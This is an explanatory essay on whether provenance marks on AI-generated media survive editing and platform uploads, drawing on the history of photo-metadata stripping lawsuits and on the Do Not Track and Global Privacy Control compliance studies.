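# Will machine-readable marks on AI-generated content survive in practice?

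## What provenance marks are and the route a file takes

A provenance mark is a machine-readable sign, in or attached to a media file, that records how the content was made. AI companies put these marks on the images, video, audio and text that their systems generate, and several camera makers put them on photographs. Readers, newsrooms and social platforms can then find out whether a picture came from an image generator or a camera without judging by eye, which no longer works well. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, a research review from Tencent, cite evidence that people can do little better than chance at telling synthesized faces from real ones.

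Much of the current effort centres on an open standard for signed provenance records from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body that Microsoft co-founded. Records that follow the standard are publicly called Content Credentials. Other marks also exist, some much older. Any mark works only if it stays with the content while people edit, upload, compress and copy the file, and if somebody then checks for it.

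### The kinds of mark

Embedded metadata, the oldest kind of provenance mark, consists of unsigned descriptive fields stored in the file next to the picture data. EXIF fields typically hold camera settings, IPTC fields hold captions and credits, and XMP is a general container for such information. Anyone can change or delete these fields with ordinary software without leaving a trace in the file.

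One of these fields, Digital Source Type, matters a good deal for AI content. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news industry, maintains its vocabulary. According to IPTC, the vocabulary began as a way to record how someone had scanned an image into a computer, and the published list, IPTC's *Digital Source Type*, still has its 2008 entries for film negatives and prints. In June 2022 IPTC added "trainedAlgorithmicMedia", for media that a trained AI model created. In July 2023 it added "compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia" because, as IPTC's *New Digital Source Type term added to support inpainting outpainting* explains, some pictures are only partly synthetic, with a region filled in or the scene extended past its original frame by an AI tool. The vocabulary has no value for "deepfake" because it describes how media was made, not the intent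 behind it.

IPTC recommends that image generators write the AI value into the file's XMP data, which is unsigned, or into a C2PA record, which is signed. Some services read the field. Google Search has been able to extract the composite value since July 2024, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Extracts Composite Images With Trained Algorithmic Media Types* (2024). However, C2PA's implementation guidance prints the composite value with an extra "d" ("composited"). A generator that copied it would write a value that software looking for IPTC's exact spelling could miss.

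A watermark sits in the content itself. An encoder makes small changes to the pixels or the sound, or steers the word choices in a text, in a pattern that people do not notice and a matching decoder can pick up. The pattern may hold some provenance data, or only a reference number that leads to a fuller record. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report, sort watermarks by who can decode them. A private watermark is readable only by a small group such as the company's own staff. A restricted one is open to licensed parties, for example journalists or platforms, and a public one has a decoder that anyone can use. So a watermark can be perfectly intact and still mean nothing to the platform that receives the file. (A visible watermark, such as a logo in the corner, needs no decoder, but anyone can crop it out or forge it.)

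A fingerprint is a compact description that software computes from the picture and checks against a database for a match. The useful type here is the perceptual hash, which works from a reduced version of the picture, so a resized or lightly edited copy still gives the same or nearly the same result. A platform cannot strip a fingerprint, because it is not added to the file. But the method fails if nobody stored the original's fingerprint beforehand, and two different pictures sometimes produce the same value. Young and colleagues therefore recommend that a person review possible matches, which can raise storage costs considerably.

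The AI label, which is separate from all of these, is the notice a viewer sees, such as a line of text beside a post saying that AI made the picture. A platform may base it on a provenance mark, the uploader's own declaration, or a classifier, which is a program that guesses from a picture's appearance whether AI made it. The platform adds the label in its own app or web page, not in the file, so the label is lost when someone saves the picture.

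### How a manifest works

The signed C2PA record is called a manifest. When an image generator produces a JPEG under C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials* (version 2.3, December 2025), the generator's software builds the manifest roughly as follows.

1. The software writes assertions, which are individual statements about the file. C2PA (2025) counts 20 standard assertions, of which two are compulsory. One records actions, in this case "created", together with the source type "trainedAlgorithmicMedia". The other is the hard binding, which ties the manifest to this particular file.
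2. For the hard binding, the software computes a cryptographic hash of the file. This is a short value that changes if even one byte of the input changes. The manifest will itself sit inside the JPEG, so the software leaves the manifest's own bytes out of the calculation.
3. The software collects the assertions into a claim, a list that gives the location and the hash of each one.
4. The software signs the claim with a private key and includes the certificate that identifies the signer.

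Each layer protects the one beneath it. Altering a pixel breaks the hard binding. Rewriting an assertion, say from "AI-generated" to "camera", creates a mismatch with its hash in the claim, and updating that hash invalidates the signature.

The certificate works as it does for secure websites. A certificate authority vouches that a key belongs to a given signer, and the checking program follows the chain of certificates up to an authority it already trusts. C2PA keeps its own trust list and runs a conformance programme for participating authorities and products. The program can rate a manifest as well-formed, valid or trusted. Trusted means that the signer's certificate leads back to an accepted authority. Certificates expire, but if the software obtained a trusted time-stamp when it signed, later checkers can confirm that the certificate was good on that date. Without a time-stamp, the manifest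 stops being valid when the certificate expires, even if the file hasn't changed.

A trusted manifest shows who made a statement and that nobody has altered it since, but the reader must still decide whether to believe the signer. C2PA separates the assertions that the signer vouches for from those it only passes on, such as text that a user typed in. Similarly, the hash can cover a GPS position in the EXIF fields and so protect it from tampering, but the signer does not vouch for the position's accuracy unless it repeats the position in an assertion of its own.

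Editing a file adds to its record. When a designer opens the JPEG in an editor that supports C2PA, crops it and exports it, the editor writes a second manifest with its own hash and signature. That manifest lists the earlier version as an "ingredient", in this case a parent. An ingredient can also be a component, which is placed inside the new work, such as a clip in a longer video, or an input, which is given to an AI model, such as a prompt. The editor copies the old manifest into the new file, and the newest manifest is the active one. The old picture is normally not copied, so nobody can later test the old hash against it. The editor therefore checks the ingredient when importing it and records the result.

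The hash in the hard binding is designed to match only one exact file, not re-encoded versions of it. If a platform compresses an uploaded picture and copies the old manifest across, the two no longer match, and checking software cannot tell whether someone tampered with the picture or attached the wrong manifest. C2PA advises programs not to display data from a manifest in that state, and requires a warning if they do. To preserve the signed history, the platform, like the editor, has to sign a new manifest that names the upload as its ingredient.

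### Finding a manifest that has come off

C2PA says in its public explainer that metadata can be removed, and offers soft binding as the remedy. A soft binding is a watermark or fingerprint that leads back to a file's manifest after the two have been separated. It relies on someone having placed a copy of the manifest in a searchable database called a manifest repository.

C2PA's guidance illustrates this with a news photograph. A publisher adds a soft binding to the picture's manifest and stores a copy of the manifest in a repository that a group of news organisations runs. The picture spreads on social media, where a platform without C2PA support resizes it and drops the manifest. When a reader right-clicks on the picture, a browser plug-in computes the soft binding and sends it to the group's look-up service. The service returns matching pictures with their manifests, and the reader checks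 by eye that one of them is the same photograph.

The check by eye is part of the design because the recovered manifest still holds the hash of the original file, which the resized copy cannot match. The link therefore depends on the watermark or fingerprint alone. C2PA warns that such matches are not exact and forbids software from using a soft binding in place of a hard one. Someone could also copy a watermark from one picture into another. To guard against this, the signer can store a fingerprint in the manifest for the look-up software to compare with the picture being checked.

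A soft-binding search can also expose a swapped manifest. In another C2PA scenario, a man removes the manifest from an old video of civil unrest, signs a new one and presents the footage as recent. A news producer runs the search, finds the original manifest with its earlier time-stamp, and decides not to trust the new one.

Recovering a manifest this way takes a fair amount of cooperation. The creator has to opt in to storing the manifest, and the repository has to stay online. The viewer's software has to support the right watermark or fingerprint method and know where to send the query. C2PA expects many linked repositories for different industries, with no central one, and has published a common protocol for searching them. For privacy reasons, it also recommends that software get the viewer's explicit consent before sending a query. Recovery therefore happens mostly when a curious viewer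 starts it, which someone scrolling through a feed is unlikely to do.

### The route of one AI image

When a commercial generator makes an image, the first risk is that the company leaves out some or all of the marks. It may write the IPTC value, a manifest and a watermark, only one of them, or none. If the company wants people to be able to recover the manifest later, this is also the natural time to store a copy in a repository.

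The user then opens the image in an editing tool. A tool that supports C2PA adds to the provenance record. One that doesn't may save the image without a manifest, or keep the old manifest, whose hash no longer matches the image. Whether the embedded metadata survives depends on the program and its export settings. Cropping and filters weaken the watermark and change the fingerprint, and repainting with an AI tool can damage both much more. Gaps in the record are not always visible. If someone crops the image in a program without C2PA support and then reopens it in one with support, the next manifest doesn't list the crop, and its signer implicitly vouches for the result.

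Next, the user uploads the file to a platform, whose servers then hold it as the user sent it. This copy probably has more of its marks than any later one will, so this is the best time to look for them. The platform may also delete attached data at this point, which removes both the embedded metadata and the manifest.

Almost immediately, the platform transcodes the picture into the sizes and formats it serves. According to C2PA's guidance, platforms without C2PA support may routinely remove or corrupt metadata during distribution. Even if the manifest stays attached, its hash no longer matches the picture, so validation fails unless the platform signs a new manifest. Watermarks and fingerprints are designed to survive this kind of re-encoding, and robust ones usually should.

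Displaying the file does not change it, but what the viewer learns depends on whether the app shows an AI label and whether it lets them open the manifest behind it.

When a viewer downloads the picture, the saved file is normally one of the platform's re-encoded versions. It lacks any attached data that re-encoding removed, even if the platform still has the original upload on its servers.

A screenshot removes more, because it copies only what is on the screen into a new file. The embedded metadata and the manifest are lost even if the platform preserved them. The watermark may survive in a rescaled image with part of the app's interface around it, and fingerprint matching has to work despite the same borders. IPTC has had a source type for screen captures since September 2024, but a screenshot program that used it would label the file correctly without identifying the AI generator.

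When someone reposts the picture on another platform, it goes through the same steps again with whatever marks remain. If it arrives without attached data, the second platform can still search for a watermark if it has the right decoder, or look for a matching fingerprint in a database if the database contains the original. If neither check succeeds, the picture is unmarked as far as the platform can tell.

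Young and colleagues rank the methods in much the same way. They rate watermarks, with or without signed metadata, as resistant to removal by platforms, and signed metadata alone as not resistant. They rate no method or combination of methods as resistant to deliberate removal.

### Four conditions for survival

Jia and colleagues put a number on part of this. They define a signal's durability as the probability that a checker can still recover it after the media has gone through a typical set of changes, given that the checker could detect it at the start:

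D = Pr(recoverable after the route | recoverable before it)

The changes used to measure durability must be those that media undergoes on its actual route, not a convenient set of laboratory distortions. A durability of 0.9 means that the signal survives nine times in ten. Jia and colleagues add that durability is not enough when, for instance, nobody trusts the signal's issuer or the claim it supports is ambiguous.

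For a viewer, a mark survives only if four conditions hold. Someone has to write the mark. The file has to carry it, in recoverable form, to the point where a service could check for it. The service has to run a detector that recognises this kind of mark. It then has to show the result as an AI label or leave it open to inspection. Durability covers only the second condition, so even a watermark that withstands every compression setting doesn't help the viewer if the service never runs the detector.

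A platform can also read a mark without keeping it. For example, it can read the manifest at upload, put an AI label on the post, and then strip the manifest during transcoding. Viewers on the platform see the label, but the copy they save has no manifest. California's AI Transparency Act treats reading and keeping as separate duties. As Young and colleagues summarise it, large platforms must from January 2027 detect standard provenance data, retain it where technically feasible, disclose what it shows and let users inspect it.

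Some invented figures show how the conditions combine. Suppose that generators write a manifest on 0.8 of AI images, that 0.9 of those manifests reach the platform intact, that the platform reads 0.7 of the ones that arrive, and that it shows a label for 0.9 of the ones it reads. Each share applies only to the images that passed the step before, so the shares multiply:

0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9 ≈ 0.45

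Out of 1,000 AI images, 800 have a manifest, 720 arrive with it, the platform reads 504, and about 454 get a label. No single step looks bad, yet more than half of the images appear without a label. Reading is the weakest step, and perfecting it would raise the labeled share to about 65%, while getting every generator to write a manifest would raise it only to about 57%. A viewer who assumed that unlabeled images were real photographs would be wrong about more than 500 of the 1,000. C2PA's explainer gives a cautious answer, beginning with "Maybe," to the question of whether people should distrust media without Content Credentials.

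Suppose that viewers download these images and post them on a second platform that reads and labels at the same rates. If the first platform stripped the manifests, the second can't label any of the images from manifests, including the 454 that had a label on the first platform. If the first platform had signed new manifests for its re-encoded copies, and 90% of those had reached the second platform intact, about 41% of the images would get a label again.

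## Photo metadata: two decades of removal on upload

Photographers and picture agencies had trouble keeping marks attached to files long before AI images existed. News agencies wanted captions and credits to stay with a picture, so in 1990 IPTC developed the Information Interchange Model (IIM), a format for storing them inside the file. Adobe adopted part of it for Photoshop a few years later, which put IPTC fields into millions of photographs, as Rijo recounts in *Explaining IPTC metadata* (2026). Adobe's newer format, XMP, followed in 2001. When photographers later began uploading their pictures to websites, the fields disappeared.

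Photo metadata is the closest precedent for today's provenance marks, and in one respect it is easier to preserve. A platform that resizes a picture only has to copy the caption and copyright notice into the new file to keep them, whereas it has to sign a new manifest to keep a signed history valid.

### The upload tests

IPTC started testing platforms after users complained that their metadata vanished when they shared photos. Its working group ran the first round in 2013, on 15 social media sites. Facebook, Twitter and Flickr removed copyright information, ProVideo Coalition reported. But IPTC's managing director, Michael Steidl, told Apogee Photo Magazine that eight services, including Dropbox, Pinterest and Tumblr, had kept the metadata in every copy a user could save.

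The second round, in 2016, also covered 15 sites. Ten of them removed at least some metadata from downloaded images, and only Behance, a portfolio site, did well at both keeping and displaying it. IPTC (2016) also found that some sites kept the metadata in downloaded pictures that were still the original size but removed it from those they had rescaled, which hints at the cause. Steidl suggested that the people checking these sites' software might not know that it removed anything. That seems plausible, since a company that wanted to get rid of copyright notices would probably remove them from full-size copies too.

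For the third round, in spring 2019, members of the working group uploaded an image with known values in many metadata fields to 16 services. They looked at what each service displayed, saved copies through the browser and any download function, and checked which fields remained. The results below come from IPTC's *Social Media Sites Photo Metadata Test Results 2019* (2019).

| Best copy a viewer could save | Services |
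|---|---|
| The original file | Dropbox, Flickr, fotocommunity, Google Drive, Google Photos, ImageSnippets, OneDrive |
| A copy with its metadata | Behance |
| A copy with some metadata missing | EyeEm, Facebook |
| A copy without metadata | Pexels, Pixabay, Twitter, Unsplash |
| None (no saving or downloading) | 500px, Instagram |

Three of the seven services in the top row are online storage, which is meant to return the same file that was uploaded. Several of the seven lost data from the other versions they served. A picture saved from a Flickr page had no XMP, one saved from Google Photos had no IIM, and the previews on Dropbox and OneDrive had no metadata at all. EyeEm dropped the Exif fields. These losses do not seem to follow a policy. A photographer's name can be stored in all three formats, and whether it survived seems to have depended on which of them a site's software handled.

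According to IPTC's *What does Facebook do with your photo metadata*, Facebook kept six rights-related IIM fields, including the creator and the copyright notice, and deleted everything in XMP. Two other IIM fields had new values after the upload, which IPTC assumes Facebook inserted. One of those values stayed the same when a second user saved the picture and uploaded it again. So Facebook's image processing could preserve a field through an upload, and apparently did so for a field that Facebook itself had filled in.

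Losing XMP matters most for AI content, because the Digital Source Type field, where a generator records that AI made an image, exists only in XMP. A platform that treated files as Facebook did in 2019 would keep the photographer's name but delete the Digital Source Type.

The three rounds show no clear trend. Half of the services in the 2019 test were new since 2016. Of the eight tested both times, five improved in some respect, though Google Photos also got worse in a few details. Twitter and Instagram had not changed. IPTC had been testing every three years, but in January 2022 Hacklines (2022) still gave the 2019 results as the latest. Newer upload tests and a 2026 crawl of the web have looked at manifests instead.

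### Why the fields disappear

The best account of how uploading removes metadata comes from a lawsuit, *Stevens v. CoreLogic* (2018). CoreLogic, a California company, makes software for the databases in which American estate agents list houses. When an agent uploaded a photograph, the software saved a copy with fewer pixels and deleted the original, because smaller images take up less storage and load faster. Judge Berzon explained that CoreLogic had built this feature on ready-made code libraries that could neither read nor write EXIF data. The smaller copies therefore lacked EXIF data by default, and keeping it would have required a deliberate decision by someone at CoreLogic.

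Other libraries, such as ImageMagick, do copy EXIF data when they resize a picture. Berzon's opinion also cites a 2015 test in which eight of 15 social media sites preserved EXIF data and seven, including Facebook, Instagram and Twitter, did not.

Saving space may be reason enough to remove metadata. The photographer John Aldred notes in *German photographer sues Facebook over image metadata stripping and wins* that users were uploading 136,000 images to Facebook every minute, so even small fields would add up. He was guessing, because he had never seen an official explanation from Facebook.

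Privacy is a much better reason for removing metadata. EXIF fields can include the camera's serial number and the place where someone took the picture, so a person who posts a photo of their living room may be publishing their home address. Aldred took the risk seriously enough to post to Facebook through Instagram, which at that time removed GPS data when Facebook did not. Most people never look at a photo's metadata, and automatic removal protects them even if they don't know about the risk. Requiring platforms to keep all metadata would take that protection away.

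A platform can protect privacy without removing all metadata. It could delete the location and serial number but keep the credit, and Facebook was already sorting fields in roughly this way in 2019. A label marking an image as AI-generated doesn't reveal anyone's address. Signed records are harder to handle, because deleting even the GPS position breaks the hard binding, and the platform then has to sign a new manifest.

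### A law that needs a guilty mind

American photographers could turn to Section 1202 of the US Copyright Act, a provision Congress passed in 1998. It forbids anyone to intentionally remove "copyright management information", such as the title, author, copyright owner and terms of use, without permission. It also forbids distributing copies of a work while knowing that someone has removed this information without permission. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights*, a claimant can choose statutory damages of $2,500 to $25,000 for each violation.

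At those rates, a platform with millions of pictures could owe enormous sums, but the risk is limited because the claimant must also prove a second kind of knowledge. The defendant must have known, or had reasonable grounds to know, that the removal "will induce, enable, facilitate, or conceal" a copyright infringement.

Berzon's opinion traces this condition to the negotiations over the 1996 WIPO Copyright Treaty, on which the law is based. The treaty's first draft would have made it unlawful to knowingly remove the information, regardless of the consequences. The required connection to infringement was added at delegates' request.

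Two property photographers, Robert Stevens and Steven Vandel, sued CoreLogic in May 2014. They argued that without metadata they had lost an important way to identify stolen pictures. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, answered that this is true of any metadata removal, so their reading would make the second condition redundant. The court required evidence that infringement was "likely, albeit not certain" to result, and Stevens and Vandel had none. Neither had ever used metadata to find a copy. Vandel knew of only two unauthorized uses, and he had learned of both from the agent who commissioned the photos. The court added that someone stealing a photo could delete the metadata anyway.

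The judges never decided whether CoreLogic had removed the data "intentionally". The operator of an automated system might avoid liability on that point as well. In *Kelly v. Arriba Soft*, an older case that the trial court cited, the claim failed because the loss of the data was only an unintended side effect, according to the summary in Midpage's *Stevens v. Corelogic, Inc* (2016).

The facts were more favorable to Victor Elias, a hotel photographer who put his name and copyright notice in the IPTC fields of his pictures and searched the web for those words to catch unauthorized copies. A company now called Shiji converted hotels' pictures to JPEGs in standard sizes for travel sites such as Expedia, and sometimes erased the metadata in the process. It had processed 220 of his photographs. If each had counted as one violation, the statutory damages would have been between $550,000 and $5.5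 million.

Elias lost too. Judge Covington, in *Victor Elias Photography, LLC v. Ice Portal, Inc* (2022), found no sign that Shiji knew photographers used metadata this way. In a 2016 arbitration, a competitor had complained about Shiji's removal of metadata, but the court held that the company had not learned from this that infringement was likely to follow. Elias also could not show where the infringers had got his pictures. They might have copied them from a hotel's own website, or taken screenshots, which never include the metadata. The Supreme Court refused to hear his appeal in January 2023, as JURIST reported in *US Supreme Court declines to review dismissal of copyright metadata removal lawsuit* (2023).

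These rulings create a circular problem for photographers. If platforms routinely remove metadata, few people will rely on it to police their work, and a platform can then plausibly say it didn't know that removal would help infringers. Above the Law (2018) complained that the CoreLogic decision raised the burden "beyond reason", and argued that a company distributing thousands of stripped photographs could be presumed to know the consequences. In 2019 the US Copyright Office recommended that Congress consider giving people more recourse against removal, according to Authors Alliance's *U.S. Copyright Office Releases Report on Moral Rights* (2019). The CoreLogic ruling still makes such claims harder to win, and the lawyer Steve Vondran, in *Why Stevens v. CoreLogic Changed DMCA §1202 Litigation* (2026), tells photographers that they can no longer assume removal gives them a case. Given the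 treaty's history, the courts probably read the statute correctly, but a rule written for people who strip credits to hide a theft hardly applies to software that strips them by default.

Section 1202 would help even less with AI marks. Its list of protected information doesn't include how a work was made, and the section addresses copyright infringement, not deception. The newer duties to preserve marks therefore come from separate laws.

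A German case had the opposite result. The Berlin photographer Rainer Steußloff sued Facebook for removing IPTC data from uploaded pictures, relying on section 95c of the German Copyright Act, which protects rights information. The court ruled for him on February 9, 2016. Facebook did not challenge the ruling, so it became final, and the company faced fines of up to €250,000 if it continued, as PetaPixel reported in *German Photographer Sued Facebook for Removing EXIF Data, and He Won* (2016). But Aldred describes the ruling as a win by default, since Facebook seems to have ignored the case. No judge weighed the arguments that defeated Stevens and Elias, or the argument that users consent to removal when they accept Facebook's terms. In 2016 Facebook removed all Exif data, but three years later it was keeping the creator and copyright fields. The ruling may have contributed to the change,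 but IPTC doesn't give a cause in its account of it.

### Who had a reason to keep them

The repair was fairly easy. Within a few months of receiving the photographers' complaint, CoreLogic changed its software to copy EXIF data into the resized images, and it needed several more months to test and install the new version everywhere. The photographers said that the new version still removed the IPTC fields. The lawsuit eventually failed, but it got more metadata preserved than IPTC's campaign had since 2011. Platforms lost nothing by ignoring IPTC, because few users knew that the fields existed, and the photographers who did care mostly had less bargaining power than the platforms.

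Picture agencies had more reason to keep the fields once a large service began to read them. Google started reading IPTC rights metadata in 2018, and in August 2020 it added a "Licensable" badge to pictures in Google Images. To get the badge, a publisher has to supply a link to the licence terms, either in the IPTC field Web Statement of Rights, which had been in the standard since 2017, or in the code of the web page. A picture agency could now win customers from a search page by filling in the field, and could lose them if its own software deleted it.

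Google went further with shopping. Rijo reports that since February 2024, Merchant Center, the service retailers use to list products on Google, has required AI-made product images to carry the IPTC value for AI-generated media and has prohibited sellers from removing it.

In both cases, whoever benefits from the mark or must supply it also controls the file that Google reads. A picture agency can fix its own website, and a retailer its own product feed. On a social network, the photographer wants the credit kept, but the platform makes the copies, and Google's rules for badges and product listings give the platform no reason to change how it makes them.

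## Do Not Track and its legally backed successor

Photo metadata disappears mostly because platforms' software drops it when making new copies. Do Not Track (DNT), a browser setting from around 2011, avoided this problem because the browser attached the signal to every request it sent. Websites normally received it intact, but nearly all of them ignored it. DNT is therefore a better guide than photo metadata to what companies do with a signal that reaches them. Several American states later made a very similar signal legally binding, and researchers have measured the effect.

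### A request that websites could ignore

When a browser loads a page, it sends a request that includes short lines of information called headers, such as one giving the user's preferred language. DNT added another, with the value 1 if the user did not want to be tracked and 0 if the user agreed to it. If the user had not chosen, the browser was supposed to send no DNT header. The browser also sent the header to the other companies' servers that usually supply a page's advertisements.

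Researchers Christopher Soghoian and Sid Stamm built the first version of Do Not Track as a Firefox add-on in July 2009. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, called for a do-not-track system in December 2010. Firefox and Internet Explorer supported the header by March 2011, and Safari, Opera and Chrome followed in 2012.

Very few advertising companies acted on it. Google offered the setting in Chrome but did not respond to the header on its own websites. In January 2019 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, closed its DNT working group, citing "insufficient deployment". Apple soon removed the setting from Safari because trackers could use the header to help tell browsers apart. Firefox removed it in February 2025, but Chrome still offers it.

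Part of the problem was that nobody had settled what "tracking" meant. A news site that received the header might stop showing ads based on a reader's browsing history but keep recording that history. Or it might stop other companies from collecting data on its pages but keep collecting its own. Either could count as honoring the request, and the reader couldn't tell which the site had chosen.

Companies also fought over who should switch the header on. In 2012 Microsoft included it in the "Express" settings of Windows 8 and Internet Explorer 10, so people who accepted those settings sent the header without specifically choosing to. The Digital Advertising Alliance, an industry group, had agreed with the US government to honor DNT, but said this applied only if browsers did not turn it on by default. Roy Fielding, who helped write the DNT proposal, then changed Apache, a widely used web server,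 to ignore the header from Internet Explorer 10. He argued that the header would protect nobody unless recipients believed that a real person had chosen it. The Apache project disabled the change a month later, and Microsoft stopped turning the header on by default in 2015.

Fielding had a point, because a header that everyone sends is little evidence of what any one person wants. But the condition also suited the advertisers. Most people leave settings alone, so few would make the request, and advertisers would lose little money by honoring it.

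Honoring Do Not Track (DNT) requests would have cost sites much more if many people had sent them. *SoK* (Vekaria, Beugin and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on web tracking, reports that advertising pays for much of the free web and depends heavily on monitoring users, and that 92% of web pages embed at least one tracker from another company. A site that honored DNT would probably have earned less from its ads, while competitors that ignored it lost nothing.

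No law required websites to honor Do Not Track (DNT) signals. California went furthest, by requiring websites that track people across other sites to disclose how they respond to the signals, but a site could comply by saying in its privacy policy that it didn't respond. The statute is reproduced in *An Overview of the History, Laws, and Technology Behind Opt-out Preference Signals* (2026), a set of slides from the state's privacy regulator, CalPrivacy.

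The Platform for Privacy Preferences Project (P3P), an earlier scheme from the 1990s, also relied on goodwill. It let websites publish their data practices in a machine-readable form, so that browsers could act on them for their users. Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*, conclude that P3P and DNT both failed because nobody enforced them. Hausladen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time*, also blame P3P's complexity. Sebastian Zimmeck, who worked on both papers, has a stake in the enforcement explanation because he helped design DNT's successor as an enforceable signal. The explanation is hard to test on DNT alone, because the lack of a law, the vague definition and the lost income all gave websites reasons to do nothing.

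### A similar signal with a law behind it

Zimmeck and other privacy researchers launched Global Privacy Control (GPC) in 2020 with a group of companies and campaigners. Technically, it is almost the same as DNT. The browser adds a header with the value 1 to each request and sets an equivalent property that scripts on the page can read. GPC has no value that signals consent. Its specification, W3C's *Global Privacy Control (GPC)* (2025), is still a draft.

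Unlike Do Not Track, Global Privacy Control (GPC) is backed by the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), which gives residents the right to stop businesses from selling or sharing their personal information. State regulations require a business that receives an opt-out signal to treat it as a valid request to opt out. In July 2021 California's attorney general confirmed that this requirement covers GPC.

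The CCPA also defines the "sale" and "sharing" that the user is asking a site to stop. A sale is any transfer of personal information for money or something else of value, and sharing is a transfer for advertising that follows people from one site to another. The request is narrower than "do not track" suggests, because a site can still record what its own visitors do and pass the data to contractors who use it only on the site's behalf. Most small businesses are exempt, since the law applies only to companies that have at least $25 million in yearly revenue, sell or share the data of at least 100,000 Californians, or earn at least half their revenue by selling or sharing such data.

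CalPrivacy also lists laws in Colorado, Connecticut, New Jersey and Oregon in its account of GPC. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Navigating Global Privacy Control's Not-So-Simple Implementation* counted ten states that would, before the end of 2025, require websites to honor GPC or a similar signal.

GPC is the closest thing to a natural experiment on giving a signal legal force. The technology and the industry were much the same as for DNT, but companies that ignored the request could now be fined. The comparison is imperfect because California defined the signal and gave it legal force at the same time, and the GPC studies have no matching figures for DNT. But GPC started from a very low base, with fewer than ten websites having adopted it by February 2021.

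Honoring the signal involves a relay between several companies.

1. The browser sends GPC with its first request, so the site knows the user's choice before it loads anything from an advertiser.
2. The site, or consent software that it has bought from another company, records the choice in a privacy string, a short code that advertisers' scripts can read. In the older format, the US Privacy String, the code "1YYN" means that the user has opted out. A newer format, the Global Privacy Platform (GPP) string, has separate sections for different states and countries.
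3. The advertisers' scripts read the string, or the site passes it on to them in web requests.
4. Each advertiser stops selling or sharing that person's data.

The choice can get lost at any of these steps. Christo Wilson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, explained one common cause in a presentation for CalPrivacy. Sites load their parts one by one, and the advertisers' scripts often start before the consent software, so an advertiser may collect the data before the string exists. A site can avoid this by checking GPC directly, since the browser provides it from the start.

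Researchers can read the string in their own browser, but they can't see what an advertiser does on its servers. Most published compliance figures therefore cover only the second step.

### What the compliance studies measured

The earliest of these figures comes from *Usability and Enforceability of Global Privacy Control* by Zimmeck, Wang and colleagues (2023), who wrote a browser extension that sent GPC to a site and then read its US Privacy String. In August 2022, 54 (12%) of the 464 sites in their sample that had such a string opted the user out.

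Hausladen and colleagues then visited the same 11,708 sites in December 2023, February 2024 and April 2024, using an internet address in Los Angeles. On each site they read the privacy strings, sent GPC, reloaded the page and read the strings again. They reported compliance of 44%, 43% and 45% for the three rounds.

These percentages are shares of the sites the researchers could check, not of all 11,708. In April 2024, 9,760 sites showed evidence of selling or sharing personal information, but only 3,566 of those had any of the four things the researchers could check: the two kinds of string, a cookie from the consent company OneTrust, and a public file in which a site declares that it supports GPC. A site counted as compliant if every one of the four that it used showed an opt-out. Of the 3,566 sites, 1,620 (45%) were compliant, 1,598 showed no opt-out anywhere, and 348 showed an opt-out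 in some places but not others.

Only about 17% of all 9,760 sites visibly complied. That figure probably understates compliance, because some sites may honor GPC by methods that the researchers could not detect, and many are too small for the law to apply. Using traffic estimates from the first round, Hausladen and colleagues put the share of data-selling sites that the law covers at 47% to 62%.

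A few large publishers and software companies can change these numbers a lot. In April 2024 only 131 of the 899 sites with a relevant GPP string (15%) used it to record an opt-out from sales. Hausladen and colleagues noticed that sites run through the advertising company Raptive opted users out only after a second reload, and told the company. Raptive found that its code was checking for GPC too late on a new visitor's first page, and fixed it, so some of what looks like defiance is evidently an unnoticed bug. Counting Raptive's 192 sites as compliant raises the figure from 15% to 36%.

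The most recent study, *One String to Rule Them All* (Aziz and Wilson, 2026), collected data from 7,896 popular websites between August and November 2025, using internet addresses in California. With GPC on, 515 of the 1,092 sites that had a GPP string (47%) set it to opt out.

The compliance figures of 15% and 47%, measured 16 months apart, are not enough to conclude that compliance tripled. Aziz and Wilson counted a string as opted out if any of its US, California or older-format sections showed an opt-out, while Hausladen and colleagues did not count the older-format section. The two samples also differ, and the Raptive repair alone accounts for much of the gap.

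The older US Privacy String allows a fairer comparison because all three research groups checked the same character in it for an opt-out. The 2022 row below comes from Zimmeck, Wang and colleagues, the 2025 row from Aziz and Wilson, and the three rows in between from Hausladen and colleagues.

| Measured | Sites with a US Privacy String | Sites that opted the user out |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | 464 | 54 (12%) |
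| December 2023 | 1,687 | 663 (39%) |
| February 2024 | 1,698 | 777 (46%) |
| April 2024 | 1,740 | 770 (44%) |
| August 2025 | 1,310 | 610 (47%) |

Compliance seems to have risen sharply in the first 16 months and then stalled just below half. However, the samples differ between groups, and Aziz and Wilson cite two other studies of sites with this string that found 38% and 50%. So the rise from 12% is probably real, but differences of a few points between later rows may not reflect any change in compliance.

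The results are worse further along the relay. On sites that used the strings, 83% of the advertisers that Aziz and Wilson observed never received one. They measured this with GPC off, but an advertiser that never gets a string can't learn from one that somebody has opted out. With GPC on, the advertising company 3Lift received a string in 45% of the requests sent to it, and Criteo in only 6%. The researchers also counted tracking pixels, invisible one-pixel images that report a visit to another company. Depending on how they opted out, only 5% to 7% of sites stopped loading the pixels entirely, and 29% to 38% loaded at least as many as before. Some of the companies behind the pixels may be contractors that the law allows to receive data, and their contracts are private.

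webXray, a company that audits websites for tracking, looked at cookies instead of strings. In March 2026 it scanned 7,587 sites popular in California, each with and without GPC, according to MLex's *Google, Meta, Microsoft fail to honor opt-outs, WebXray audit finds* (2026). It found that 55% of sites set advertising cookies in spite of the signal, as reported in PPC Land's *Audit finds Google, Meta and Microsoft set ad cookies*. The failure rates for individual companies, in The Markup's *Websites break California privacy law at 'industrial scale,' survey finds* (2026), were 86% for Google, 69% for Meta and 50% for Microsoft. webXray found that Meta's trackers didn't check for the signal at all.

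All three companies disputed the findings. Google said the audit was based on a misunderstanding of how its products work, and Microsoft told The Markup that it needs some cookies for operational purposes. Microsoft's answer has some legal weight because the CCPA restricts selling and sharing data, not setting cookies. An advertising cookie set after an opt-out is therefore a reason for suspicion but doesn't prove a violation. Pixel Envy's *WebXRay Audit Finds Opt-Out Tracking Requests Are Not Honoured* points out that webXray also has a commercial interest in finding violations, since it markets its product to lawyers who sue over them.

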